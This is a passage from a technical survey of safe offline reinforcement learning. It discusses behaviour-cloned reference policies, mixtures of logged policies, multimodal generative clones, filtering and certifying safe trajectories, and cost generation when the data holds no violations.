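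A calibration check tests the probabilities more directly. Among held-out states where the clone gives braking a probability of about 5%, the driver should have braked in about 5%. Calibration matters especially when a method divides by the clone's probabilities to reweight whole trajectories. A clone that understates the probability of the logged action by 5% at each of 50 steps inflates a trajectory's weight by a factor of about 13. But a calibrated clone can still fail to learn when to brake. If the driver brakes half the time in one-tenth of the states and never in the rest, a clone that brakes 5% of the time in every state is perfectly calibrated. It therefore helps to repeat the test separately for states close to a violation, such as those with a short gap to the car ahead.

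The identity behind WSAC's comparison with logged actions offers another test. For any function f of state and action, the average of

f(s, β̂) − f(s, a)

over held-out records should be close to zero if the clone matches the behaviour policy. If f equals 1 for hard braking and 0 otherwise, the test compares how often the clone and the driver brake hard. If f is a cost critic, it shows whether the clone favours actions that the critic considers more expensive. The records must be new, since the count estimator gives exactly zero on its own training data for every f.

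None of these tests checks the clone in the states that its own actions lead to. One way to do so is to estimate the clone's total cost and compare it with the average cost of the logged trajectories. Suppose 400 trajectories have an average cost of 8 with a standard deviation of 10, which gives a standard error of 0.5. An estimate of 11 for the clone is then six standard errors too high, so something is wrong with either the clone or the estimate. Both figures must use the same discounting, and the logged trajectories must be an unfiltered sample, which those in DSRL are not. Agreement between the figures is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the estimate usually comes from a cost critic, which is least reliable at the unseen states where the clone is most likely to fail. A clone that is too cautious in some states and too risky in others can also match the average.

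A clone's overall performance is also a poor guide to its value as a reference. In the helicopter tests, the pseudo-count clone performed worse than the neural clone at both dataset sizes, yet Soft-SPIBB achieved a higher average return with it. In the worst 1% of runs, Soft-SPIBB did better with the neural clone, so choosing a clone by Soft-SPIBB's average return would have led to worse failures.

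## Data collected by several policies

Most results in the previous section assume that one policy produced the data, but many datasets come from several. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, point out that patients often see different doctors who follow different policies. DSRL is also a mixture of many policies. Cloning such a dataset estimates an average of the policies behind it:

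β̄(a | s) = Σ ωᵢ(s) βᵢ(a | s),  with ωᵢ(s) = pᵢ dᵢ(s) / Σ pⱼ dⱼ(s).

Here pᵢ is the share of trajectories that come from policy βᵢ, and dᵢ(s) is the share of time that this policy spends in state s. The weights ωᵢ therefore change from state to state. Suppose a cautious driver and a hasty driver record the same number of trips. The cautious driver spends 10% of the time close behind another car and brakes in 90% of those moments. The hasty driver spends 30% of the time there and brakes in 10% of those moments. Three-quarters of the records from this state come from the hasty driver, so the average policy brakes in only 30% of them. Risky policies spend more time in risky states, so they tend to dominate the average in the states where safe behaviour matters most.

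### One policy with the same occupancy

Neither driver behaves like this average, but it does have the same occupancy as the two drivers together. Laroche and colleagues prove this for any mixture of policies, with finite or continuous states and actions, whenever the discount factor is below 1. Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes* contains earlier results of this kind for simpler problems. The matching policy depends only on the current state:

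β̄(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s),

where d is the occupancy of the whole group. For finite problems the proof is short. The occupancy of any group satisfies the balance equation

d(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

in which p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state and P the probability of each next state. The equation holds no matter who chose the actions, because the next state depends only on the present state and action. By definition, d(s, a) = d(s) β̄(a | s). Substituting this gives the balance equation for β̄ itself, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The two occupancies must therefore be equal.

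Expected reward and expected cost depend only on occupancy, so β̄ has the same expected reward and cost as the group. The result also holds for policies whose actions depend on earlier parts of an episode. If an agent was still learning while it collected the data, each episode's version of the agent counts as one member of the group.

Laroche and colleagues use the result to extend the guarantee for SPIBB with a cloned baseline. Their proof adds one term, J_r(β̄) − J_r(β), to the two that Simão and colleagues bounded for a single policy. This term is zero because β̄ has the same expected reward as the group β, and the same holds for cost. However, the guarantee is now relative to the group's average. If half the drivers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 40, a policy that matches the baseline may have an expected cost of 20.

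Benchmarks often cut episodes off at a fixed length, which weakens the result. The matching policy may then need different action probabilities at each time step, as in the version in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024). If every driver speeds only in the second half of a trip, a clone that ignores time will also speed in the first half. Filtering trajectories by their outcomes, as DSRL does, can also make lucky outcomes more common in the data than in the environment. P then no longer describes the recorded transitions, and there may be no policy with the dataset's occupancy.

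### The same average cost, but different trips

Two policies with the same occupancy can still produce very different trajectories. Suppose each trip has 40 steps and speeding costs 1 per step. Half the drivers never speed and half always do, so each logged trip costs either 0 or 40. If the recorded state does not show which kind of driver is driving, the clone speeds with probability 0.5 at every step, independently of what it did before. Its total cost has the same mean as the logged trips, 20, but its standard deviation is only √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2.

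| Budget | Logged trips over budget | Clone's trips over budget |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 92% |
| 25 | 50% | 4% |

With a limit on expected cost, the clone and the group both fail with a budget of 15 and both pass with a budget of 25. With a limit on the cost of each trip, the clone does much worse than the group with a budget of 15 and much better with a budget of 25. Laroche and colleagues also prove that every trajectory the group can produce remains possible under β̄. That guarantee has little practical value here, because the chance of a trip without any speeding under β̄ is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

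This averaging also makes the cautious drivers look unusual. A policy that never speeds has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the clone at every step, which adds up to 27.7 over the trip. Its divergence from the actual distribution of logged trips is only 0.69 in total, because half of those trips contain no speeding. If a method limits divergence from the clone to 0.1 per step, the safest policy it allows still speeds 28% of the time and has an expected cost of 11.2. The problem therefore has no solution with a budget of 10, even though half the drivers had no cost.

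The error is larger for methods that reweight whole trajectories. To evaluate the policy that never speeds, these methods should give each cautious trip a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. If they instead divide by the product of the clone's probabilities over the trip's 40 steps, the weight becomes 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Weights for individual state-action pairs avoid this error because they depend only on occupancy.

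Adding information to the clone's input can separate the drivers again. If the state includes the car's current speed, a clone that starts fast will be in the same states as the hasty drivers and keep speeding. Including recent actions has the same effect. With either input, the clone reproduces the logged mixture, in which half the trips have a cost of 40. The Constrained Decision Transformer of Liu and colleagues also takes the cost still to come as an input, and setting it to 0 selects the cautious drivers' actions.

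### Two good actions with a bad average

We have assumed so far that the clone can represent the average policy. A model that is too simple to do so adds another error. Suppose half the drivers steer at −1 and half at +1 to avoid an obstacle that occupies the range from −0.3 to 0.3. The Gaussian that best fits these actions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and more data of the same kind will not change that. A clone that samples from this Gaussian steers into the obstacle with probability 0.24, and one that uses its mean always does.

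The Gaussian is also harmful as a reference. Its density at 0 is 1.65 times its density at −1 or +1, so a penalty on unlikely actions pushes the learned policy towards the obstacle. In other tasks, two good actions may average to no movement. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a Gaussian policy hardly moved when it started between opposite goals, while a diffusion policy headed for different goals. Although both policies learned by reinforcement learning rather than cloning, the averaging is the same.

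A policy that is Gaussian at each step can still take two different routes. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) gives an example in which small random deviations grow, so a slight drift to the left makes the next action steer further left. All 128 simulated runs avoid an obstacle, some on each side. This works when the agent can commit to a side gradually, but not when it must choose in a single step.

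### Models that can represent several choices

Four types of generative model often replace the single Gaussian. The table compares them with it.

| Model | What it learns | Cost of drawing one action | Probability of a given action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | a mean and a spread | one network pass | exact |
| Variational autoencoder | a decoder that turns a random code into an action | one pass | usually only a lower bound |
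| Diffusion | the noise in a noisy action | about ten passes or more | a bound, or an estimate with extra computation |
| Flow | a velocity that carries noise to an action | several passes, often about ten | computable, but expensive |
| Energy-based | a score for each candidate action | a search over candidates | only relative to other actions |

The right model depends on how a method uses its reference policy. BCQ only draws samples from it, so any of these models works. SPIBB and methods with a density threshold need probabilities, which are easiest to get from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.

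Dividing each action dimension into bins can also represent several peaks and gives exact probabilities. But *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) warns that this can miss how the dimensions depend on each other. If half the drivers steer left and brake while the other half steer right and accelerate, a model that predicts steering and speed independently gets the combination wrong half the time.

**Variational autoencoders.** During training, an encoder compresses the logged action into a code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the action from that code. The loss adds a KL penalty, multiplied by β_KL (a weight, not a policy), that keeps these codes close to the distribution used to draw random codes later. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, show that the code must carry at least log K units of information to distinguish K equally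 likely choices without error. The KL penalty is at least as large as this information, so when β_KL is high, separating the choices can increase the loss more than better reconstruction reduces it.

In the obstacle example, a decoder that ignores the code has an average absolute error of 1. Separating left from right removes this error but adds at least 0.69 β_KL to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if β_KL is below about 1.4. A common default in robotics is 10, which Datres and colleagues conclude will probably produce policies with a single mode. In their experiments, success fell towards zero as β_KL increased. BCQ and the method of Keswani and colleagues both use this type of model to propose actions, so β_KL also affects which actions they can select.

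**Flow and diffusion models.** A flow model starts from random noise u and moves it gradually to an action. Training mixes the noise with a logged action a,

a_t = (1 − t)u + ta,

and teaches the network to predict the velocity a − u from a_t, t and the state. At t = 0, the mixture contains no information about the action, so the best prediction in the obstacle example points towards the average, 0. The paths to −1 and +1 separate only later.

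The resulting map from noise to action is continuous, so some noise values must lead to actions between −0.3 and 0.3. If the map is symmetric and has a constant slope L across this range, the chance of hitting the obstacle is the probability that the noise u satisfies |u| < 0.3/L. This is 24% when L = 1, the same as for the Gaussian, and 2.4% when L = 10. Even at 2.4%, if a method like BCQ draws ten candidate actions, at least one of them would hit the obstacle 21% of the time.

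Datres and colleagues prove a general form of this trade-off. The steepness of the map times the probability of invalid actions has a lower bound that grows with the distance between modes and the number of modes covered. They tested several models on four simulated navigation tasks in which the policy received one image and had to output a complete 60-step path.

| Task | Valid routes | Success with regression | Success with a flow model |
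|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 0 | 0.41 |

Regression, which predicts a single action, followed the invalid average path on every task. On the two hardest tasks, the flow model covered all or nearly all the routes, but more than half of its paths failed. Its learned maps from noise to paths were less steep on these tasks, and about half of the noise values between valid routes gave invalid paths. A model can therefore cover every choice in the data and still be an unsafe reference policy.

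### How much the choice of model matters in practice

These tasks were designed to have several valid answers, and results on standard robotics benchmarks are different. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow models with regression on 28 cloning benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression did about as well on most benchmarks and fell clearly behind only on a few tasks that require high precision.

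Pan and colleagues also replaced the flow model's samples with the average of 64. Averaging should have caused many failures if the model had learned distinct choices, but success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on a pushing task, from 0.99 to 0.97 in a simulated kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. A simpler policy with two steps matched the flow model, which used nine. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow models to computing an action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training.

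This explanation may also apply to an older result for energy-based cloning, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) repeats. On an insertion task with a tolerance of 1 mm, the energy-based model succeeded 83.3% of the time and the regression model 6.7%. The task demands precision, so the gap does not show that the energy-based model did better because it can represent several choices.

Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct choices the benchmark datasets contain by clustering the actions that follow similar states. The average was between 1.01 and 1.14 in five simulated benchmarks with ten-step action sequences. For a real robot that grasped tissue in two ways, the average was 1.47 with ten-step sequences and 2.27 with 30-step sequences. Regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. One generative model learned only one of the grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time.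 Losing a choice is therefore acceptable in a final policy if the remaining one is good, but it is riskier in a reference policy, because the learned policy may need the choice that the cloned reference has lost.

The low averages give limited reassurance about safety. A dataset would average 1.14 if 14% of its states had two choices and the rest had one, and those 14% could be the states near obstacles. The estimate also ignores any choice that makes up less than 2.5% of the actions, which would exclude most emergency manoeuvres. None of these benchmarks has a cost budget.

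Direct evidence from safe reinforcement learning is older. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy by weighted cloning. The weights favour reward in states where violations are avoidable and low hazard elsewhere. The paper then replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian. The table shows normalised costs on six DSRL tasks, with a budget of 10.

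| Task | Diffusion | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 2.82 |

Cost rose on every task, and the Gaussian stayed within budget on only one. The comparison does not report rewards, and it tests the learned policy rather than a clone. DRCORL (Guo et al., 2025) also ends with a Gaussian policy but regularizes it with a diffusion model, and it consistently met its budgets. These results suggest that fitting a Gaussian directly to mixed data is riskier than using one for the final policy, although the methods differ in many other ways.

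### Too few actions at each state

Guo and colleagues assume that their diffusion model learns the behaviour policy perfectly. With sparse data, a flexible model may instead memorise the logged actions. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested this on an artificial task with four valid ranges of actions at every state. They trained each diffusion model on 1,000 state-action pairs, made up of either 1,000 states with one action each, 100 states with ten each, or ten states with 100 each.

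At the training states, the first model kept reproducing the one action in its data for each state, so drawing 100 samples instead of ten yielded actions in hardly any new ranges. The model trained on 100 actions per state used all four ranges about equally. With 100,000 pairs, one action per state was enough, because the model learned from similar states.

As a remedy, Chew Chia and colleagues propose sampling several actions from the original policy at the same state, which an offline learner cannot do. A clone that memorises one action per state loses the other drivers' actions, much as a clone trained on little data loses rare actions. DSRL has far more than 1,000 records per task, so the experiment does not show that this happens on the benchmark. One can test for it by comparing the clone's samples at a state with the logged actions at the nearest neighbouring states.

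### When policies disagree only in some states

Drivers may behave almost identically on an open road and very differently at a junction. A single penalty weight then lets the learner change its behaviour easily at the junction but hardly at all on the open road. For a Gaussian reference with standard deviation σ, shifting the learned policy's mean by δ adds δ² / (2σ²) to the KL divergence. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.125 where the drivers varied widely (σ = 1), but 12.5 where they nearly agreed (σ = 0.1).

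A penalty based on the spread of actions is sensible if the drivers agreed because only one action was safe. But it treats that case the same as one where the drivers shared a bad habit, or where all the records came from one driver. Low variety also isn't evidence of good coverage, since the cost critic can't learn about the alternatives from a hundred nearly identical actions.

Where the drivers disagree, a penalty that pulls the policy towards every logged action can leave it in the middle. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, address this with a method called Adaptive Weighted Constraint. "Constraint" here means the tie to logged actions, not a cost budget. The method gives more weight to logged actions that are close to the current policy's action π(s):

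w(s, a) = 1 / ( ‖π(s) − a‖² + ε_w ),

where ε_w is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It normalises the weights at each state, discards actions whose weight is below a threshold, and trains a network to output the weighted geometric median of the rest. This is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the remaining actions. The policy then maximises predicted reward minus its squared distance from this point.

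Suppose the current policy steers at 0.4 in the obstacle example. The logged action +1 gets 84% of the weight and −1 gets 16%. Their weighted mean is 0.69, but their weighted median is +1, because +1 has more than half the weight. The policy therefore moves towards an action that a driver took. If the current policy steers at 0, the weights are equal and every point between −1 and +1 is a median, including those inside the obstacle. The method then depends on the reward critic or chance to break the tie.

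Chen and colleagues report the best score on five of nine D4RL locomotion tasks. On a hopping robot's replay buffer, which mixes data from many stages of training, their method scored 102.1 and TD3+BC scored 60.9. These tasks have no costs, and the weights depend only on distance. If the current policy is closer to the hasty drivers, the reference will move towards them. A version for safe learning could also weight actions by predicted cost, but then errors in the cost critic would affect the reference too.

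### Memory and missing information

Sometimes a single policy looks like a mixture of several because it uses information missing from the records. Suppose a doctor gives a drug on nine consecutive days and then stops, but the recorded state does not include the number of doses so far. Nine-tenths of the logged decisions are to give the drug, so a policy cloned from these records stops with probability 0.1 each day. Its patients also receive nine doses on average, but 10% receive none, 41% receive fewer than five and 12% receive at least 20.

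This example is adapted from Laroche and colleagues, who use it to show that policies with the same occupancy can produce episodes of different lengths. If harm depends on the total dose, the clone may be dangerous even though its average is right. Adding the dose count to the state solves the problem, because the doctor's decision then depends only on the state.

The example also shows an error in how most methods weight records. Matching discounted occupancy requires weighting each record at step t by γᵗ, which ordinary cloning doesn't do. With γ = 0.9, the matching policy stops with probability 0.06 a day, while the ordinary clone stops with probability 0.1. The doctor's discounted number of doses is 6.1, but the clone's is 4.7. Unweighted counts do match the undiscounted total here, so the right choice depends on whether the budget is on discounted or undiscounted cost.

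Missing information about the patient is more serious. Suppose 10% of patients are allergic to the drug. The doctor asks about allergies but does not record the answers, and gives the drug only to the other 90%. In the data, patients with identical records receive the drug nine times out of ten and never have a reaction. A perfect clone gives it to a random 90% of patients, so 9% of all patients have a reaction.

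The occupancy result does not apply, because it assumes that the outcome depends only on the recorded state and the action. The usual protections also fail. The cost critic assigns the drug zero cost. A policy that always gives the drug seems close to the data and well covered, because its KL divergence from the clone is only 0.11 and its largest density ratio is 1.11. But it harms 10% of patients, and more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

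A more flexible model does not help either. It can learn that the doctor sometimes gives the drug and sometimes withholds it, but it still has to choose at random. Datres and colleagues list different styles, equally good options and missing information as possible reasons for several actions at the same state. Choosing at random may be harmless in the first two cases. It is often impossible to tell from the records alone which reason applies, so someone has to ask the decision-makers what they knew at the time.

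## Data that is unsafe or shows only one side

A clone that copies the behaviour policy perfectly also copies its violations. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) cloned the complete datasets of 15 DSRL tasks and met the cost budget on only two. A method that stays close to such a clone stays close to an unsafe policy, and a guarantee relative to the clone allows the same cost. The usual fixes remove the unsafe data or give it less weight. Other datasets contain no violations, so a method cannot learn from them where behaviour becomes unsafe.

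### Cloning only the safe trajectories

The simplest fix is to discard every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the budget and clone the rest. In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared this safe clone with four others on five robot tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, with a budget of 10. One clone used all the data and one used only high-cost ("risky") trajectories. The "boundary" clone used trajectories with costs near the budget, and the "frontier" clone used those whose reward was close to the highest available at their cost. The table gives each result as normalised reward / normalised cost.

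| Training data | AntRun | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 / 1.45 | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 2.81 | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 1.03 |
| Safe | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.39 |
| Risky | 0.95 / 3.14 | 0.84 / 2.52 | 0.97 / 2.71 | 0.80 / 3.89 | 0.67 / 4.17 | 0.85 / 3.29 |
| Boundary | 0.86 / 1.04 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.24 | 0.63 / 3.57 | 0.79 / 1.14 |
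| Frontier | 0.95 / 1.55 | 0.90 / 1.51 | 0.99 / 1.58 | 0.86 / 3.11 | 0.75 / 3.44 | 0.89 / 2.24 |

Of the clones, only the safe clone met the budget on every task, but it had the lowest average reward. On DroneRun, filtering reduced the reward by a third even though the clone of all the data was already well within budget. The boundary clone exceeded the budget on two tasks because data close to the limit leaves no margin for cloning errors. The Constrained Decision Transformer met the budget on all five tasks with an average reward of 0.83, so these datasets support better safe policies than filtering produces.

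Haroon and Fleming's newer results cover more tasks, with budgets of 20 for the speed-limit tasks and 25 for the others. Their safe clone met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks. It failed on SwimmerVelocity (a cost of 36.8), PointButton2 (32.9) and PointCircle2 (44.2), although every trajectory in its training data was within budget. Haroon and Fleming attribute the small violations to training trajectories just under the limit and the large ones to cloning error.

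Filtering also leaves much less data. Safe trajectories made up 9% to 52% of the datasets in their study. If the filter keeps only nine of the 100 records at a state, the clone is likely to miss rare actions there, just as it would with a small dataset.

### Trajectories that were safe by luck

A trajectory's cost depends on chance as well as on the agent's choices, but a filter uses only the recorded cost. Suppose an episode has one step, and the logged action costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of 1. With a budget of 0.5, the 90% of trajectories that cost nothing pass the filter. A policy cloned from them takes the same action, so its expected cost is still 1, twice the budget.

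For one-step episodes, filtering multiplies each action's share of the data by its chance of passing:

β_safe(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) Pr(cost ≤ κ | s, a).

If the action always cost 1, its expected cost would be the same, but the filter would remove it completely. Filters therefore work well against steady costs and badly against rare, large ones such as collisions. Suppose 80% of the records show the risky action and 20% show a harmless one. Filtering lowers the risky action's share only to 78%, so the clone's expected cost is 0.78.

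Longer episodes have the same problem. Suppose each of 100 steps incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does. The expected total cost is 10, but about 32% of the trajectories stay within a budget of 8, and their average cost is 6.7. Using that average to predict the clone's cost would underestimate it by a third. More data would make the prediction more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

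Liu and colleagues point out that luck can also come from the starting state. In a navigation task, some layouts have no hazards between the robot and its goal. Filtering keeps many of these easy episodes and few of the difficult ones, so the clone is trained on few situations where safe behaviour takes skill.

Liu and colleagues tested a related problem by relabelling a few high-cost DroneRun trajectories as low-cost. The Constrained Decision Transformer had a normalised cost of 0.58 on clean data. With 2% of the trajectories relabelled, its cost was 1.32 with a density filter that removes isolated trajectories from the cost-reward plane, and 0.86 with an alternative that spreads the method's reliance on the best-looking trajectories over their neighbours. Both techniques rely on lucky trajectories being rare. In the one-step example, lucky trajectories make up 90% of the data, so a density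 filter would be more likely to remove the unlucky ones.

A cost critic trained by squared error on all the records avoids this selection error, because it averages over outcomes and gives the risky action its true cost of 1. That average must include the unlucky trajectories, so training the critic on filtered data would bring the error back.

### Giving safer actions more weight

The method in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, called LSPC, uses a cost critic in this way. Its input is a dataset with rewards and costs. LSPC first learns the critic Q_c(s, a) and V_c(s), a baseline cost for the state that leans towards the cheaper logged actions. It then trains a conditional variational autoencoder to reproduce the logged actions and weights each record by

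exp( λ( V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a) ) ),

where λ here is a fixed setting, not a Lagrange multiplier. Actions with a lower predicted cost get more weight.

In an earlier example, 90% of the records at a state had action A, with a cost of 1.0, and 10% had action B, with no cost. To meet the budget of 0.1, a policy had to choose B 90% of the time, which meant moving far from the behaviour policy. LSPC's weighting counts B e^λ times as much as A, which raises B's share to 45% at λ = 2 and 90% at λ = 4.4. At that higher value, the weighted clone meets the budget, so a learner can stay close to it.

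LSPC generates actions by drawing the autoencoder's random codes only from the most probable region of their distribution, which excludes unusual actions. This policy is called LSPC-S. To earn more reward, LSPC-O adds a second encoder, trained to choose codes within the same region that lead to high-reward actions. In both policies, the safety of the permitted actions depends on the cost critic's accuracy. Weighting also cannot add actions that the data lack, so if every logged action at a state is dangerous, LSPC still learns a mixture of dangerous actions. The paper reports higher reward and better safety than existing methods on standard benchmarks, but a later test shows that LSPC performs poorly when the data contain no violations.

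Haroon and Fleming argue that weighting individual actions is the wrong approach in principle. Their example is a corridor where each step offers a safe action that costs 0 and a risky action that costs 1. If a fifth of the trajectories are safe throughout and the rest take the safe action 70% of the time, 76% of all logged actions are safe. Counting each safe action 20 times raises that share to 98.4%, but a policy cloned from the reweighted data still has only about a one in six million chance of avoiding every risky action over 1,000 steps. A policy cloned only from the zero-cost trajectories is always safe.

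The example assumes a budget of zero. The weighted clone's expected cost over 1,000 steps is about 15.5, which would meet a budget of 20. The argument is therefore much stronger when every step must be safe than when only the average cost is limited.

Haroon and Fleming also tested weighting on nine DSRL tasks. Weights derived from the true cost of each step gave an average cost of 235 on HalfCheetahVelocity, compared with 106 for an unweighted clone. Weights that compared the predicted costs of different actions did better, but still exceeded the budget of 25 on three navigation tasks, with costs of 31.5 to 49.6. Sharper weights met the budget on one of the three, PointGoal1, where reward fell from 17.5 to 10.8. These tests did not include LSPC, whose restriction on codes might help.

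A compromise would be to keep the safe segments of unsafe trajectories, but a segment can incur no cost even as the robot heads straight for a hazard. Haroon and Fleming found that cloning safe segments met the budget on only two of 15 tasks. On PointCircle1, the clone's cost was 180, compared with 4.7 for the clone of whole safe trajectories.

### Learning from the unsafe trajectories too

Filtering loses the information in the trajectories it discards. In 2025, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham proposed using that information by classifying trajectories. They divide the dataset into desirable trajectories, which are safe and earn high reward, and undesirable ones, which are unsafe or earn low reward. They train a classifier to separate the two sets, then use its scores to train a policy to produce desirable trajectories and avoid undesirable ones.

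The labels still depend on chance. In the one-step example, the same action appears in both sets, and 90% of its trajectories are labeled safe. A well-calibrated classifier can learn this percentage, but the labels do not show whether a failure has a cost of 1 or 10. The method also requires a cost for every trajectory, which may be hard to obtain.

### Testing a sample of the selected data

Haroon and Fleming's own method needs less information about cost. It starts from pairs of short segments, and each pair has a label showing which segment is safer but not by how much. In the experiments, these labels came from the benchmark's recorded costs rather than from human labellers.

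A network learns a safety value V(s) for each state from these pairs, using

Pr(segment x is safer than y) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( ΣV(y) − ΣV(x) ) ),

where each sum covers the states in a segment. A trajectory's score is the average of V over its states. The 1,000 training pairs covered only 1.4% to 4.2% of the states in each dataset, so nearly all scores rely on generalisation. Averaging over a whole trajectory reduces the errors at individual states. The method then proposes to keep the trajectories with the highest scores.

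To decide how many trajectories to keep, the method draws 200 at random from the dataset and obtains a label for each showing whether it is over budget. The user sets a limit α on the share of unsafe trajectories in the selected data and a limit δ on the risk of a false certificate. The main experiments use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. The first candidate selection is the top 15% of trajectories by score, and later candidates extend to the top 70%.

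Suppose the dataset has 1,000 trajectories and 30 of the 200 labelled ones fall in the top 15%. This group contains 150 trajectories, so it is more than 25% unsafe if at least 38 are unsafe. If exactly 38 were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories among the 30 would be 6.8%, and for five or fewer it would be 16.2%. The group therefore passes the test if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. These probabilities are exact and require no assumption about how costs are distributed, because they come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement.

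If a group passes, the method tests the next larger one, and it stops at the first failure. It then certifies the largest group that passed. The method can certify a bad group only if the first bad group in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ, so testing several groups does not increase this risk.

The test often rejects acceptable data. In the example, a group with 20% unsafe trajectories passes only about 23% of the time, and one with 10% passes about 85%. When even the first group fails, the method returns a cautious selection without a certificate.

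### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers only the data that the method selects, not the cost of a policy trained on that data. It limits the probability of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the trajectories are unsafe, meaning over budget. On SwimmerVelocity, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 58.9, with a budget of 20. That selection was an uncertified fallback, but certifying it would not have changed the cloned policy.

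The test counts a trajectory as safe even if it stayed within the budget by luck. In the one-step example, 10% of the trajectories exceed the budget, so the dataset meets the 25% limit and the test would certify it given a large enough sample, even though the clone's expected cost would be twice the budget.

The 10% limit on false certificates also covers all runs of the procedure, including those that issue no certificate. On AntVelocity, fewer than 1% of repeated draws of the 200 labels produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. The overall error rate was within the limit, but anyone who received a certificate would have been misled. Haroon and Fleming therefore advise users to estimate how often the procedure certifies and to trust its certificates less when they are rare.

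In the main experiments, the method met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, as many as the safe clone, which requires a label for every trajectory. Only four of the method's selections were certified. A classifier trained on the 200 labels, without segment comparisons, met the budget on 11 tasks. The comparisons therefore added little to the safety of the policies, and their main benefit was to leave all 200 labels free for the test.

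Other learners can use a certified selection too. Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on three certified selections for each of the four tasks, and it met the budget in all 36 runs. On PointGoal1, its cost fell from 36.8 with the full data to 5.4 with the main selection, but its reward also fell, from 20.2 to 5.2. With the looser limit of α = 0.40, its cost on the same task rose to 41.5, compared with 12.3 for plain cloning. A method trained to get high reward can still find and copy the unsafe trajectories in a mostly safe dataset.

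Certifying a policy requires running it. From test episodes pooled over the 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming estimated that the probability of exceeding the budget was 22.4% for their method and 62.7% for a policy cloned from all the data. These tests give direct evidence about the policies, but the policies can exceed the budget during testing.

### Data without violations

If every recorded cost is zero, the cost critic can satisfy its consistency equation by predicting zero everywhere:

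Q_c(s, a) = 0 + γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ] = 0.

If the data contains no violations, every policy appears to meet the budget, and the learner simply maximises reward. A policy cloned from such data can also be unsafe. Suppose a person stops a robot each time it is about to hit something. The records contain no collisions, but they do show the robot moving towards obstacles, so a clone that runs without the person continues into them.

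In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks but kept states from which a violation was unavoidable. A policy cloned from the remaining data exceeded the cost budget of 10 on all 17 tasks. Thirteen of these tasks also appear in Haroon and Fleming's study, so the average total costs in the two studies can be roughly compared.

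| Clone's training data | Eight Goal and Button tasks | Five speed-limit tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (Haroon and Fleming) | 48 | 103 |
| Safe segments (Haroon and Fleming) | 58 | 22 |
| Data with violations removed (Xue and colleagues) | 45 | 51 |
| Whole safe trajectories (Haroon and Fleming) | 20 | 14 |

The two teams trained their clones separately, so small differences between their results mean little. On the Goal and Button tasks, removing the violations but keeping the steps that led up to them seems to have barely helped. On the speed-limit tasks, it roughly halved the cost, but cloning whole safe trajectories reduced the cost far more. A dataset without violations is therefore much safer to clone if the agents avoided danger themselves than if someone intervened or deleted the violations afterwards.

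### PROCO: writing a cost function and simulating violations

Xue and colleagues supply the missing information with PROCO, which combines a written description of danger with simulated violations. PROCO has four steps.

1. A large language model receives a description of the task, the meaning of each state variable and the safety rule. It writes a cost function that labels states as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be more cautious than the rule.
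2. PROCO checks the function on up to 100 known unsafe records, all of which it should flag. It also checks that the share of the safe dataset flagged as unsafe falls within a range chosen in advance. If either check fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
3. Several neural networks learn from the data to predict the next state. Starting from logged states, PROCO simulates short sequences with the current policy and some added noise, and keeps those that the cost function flags.
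4. A safety critic learns from the real and simulated data. An existing offline method uses this critic to train its policy on the real records, with rewards also learned only from real data.

The safety critic estimates whether a violation is avoidable. Let h(s) be −1 for a safe state and +1 for an unsafe one. The critic's target is

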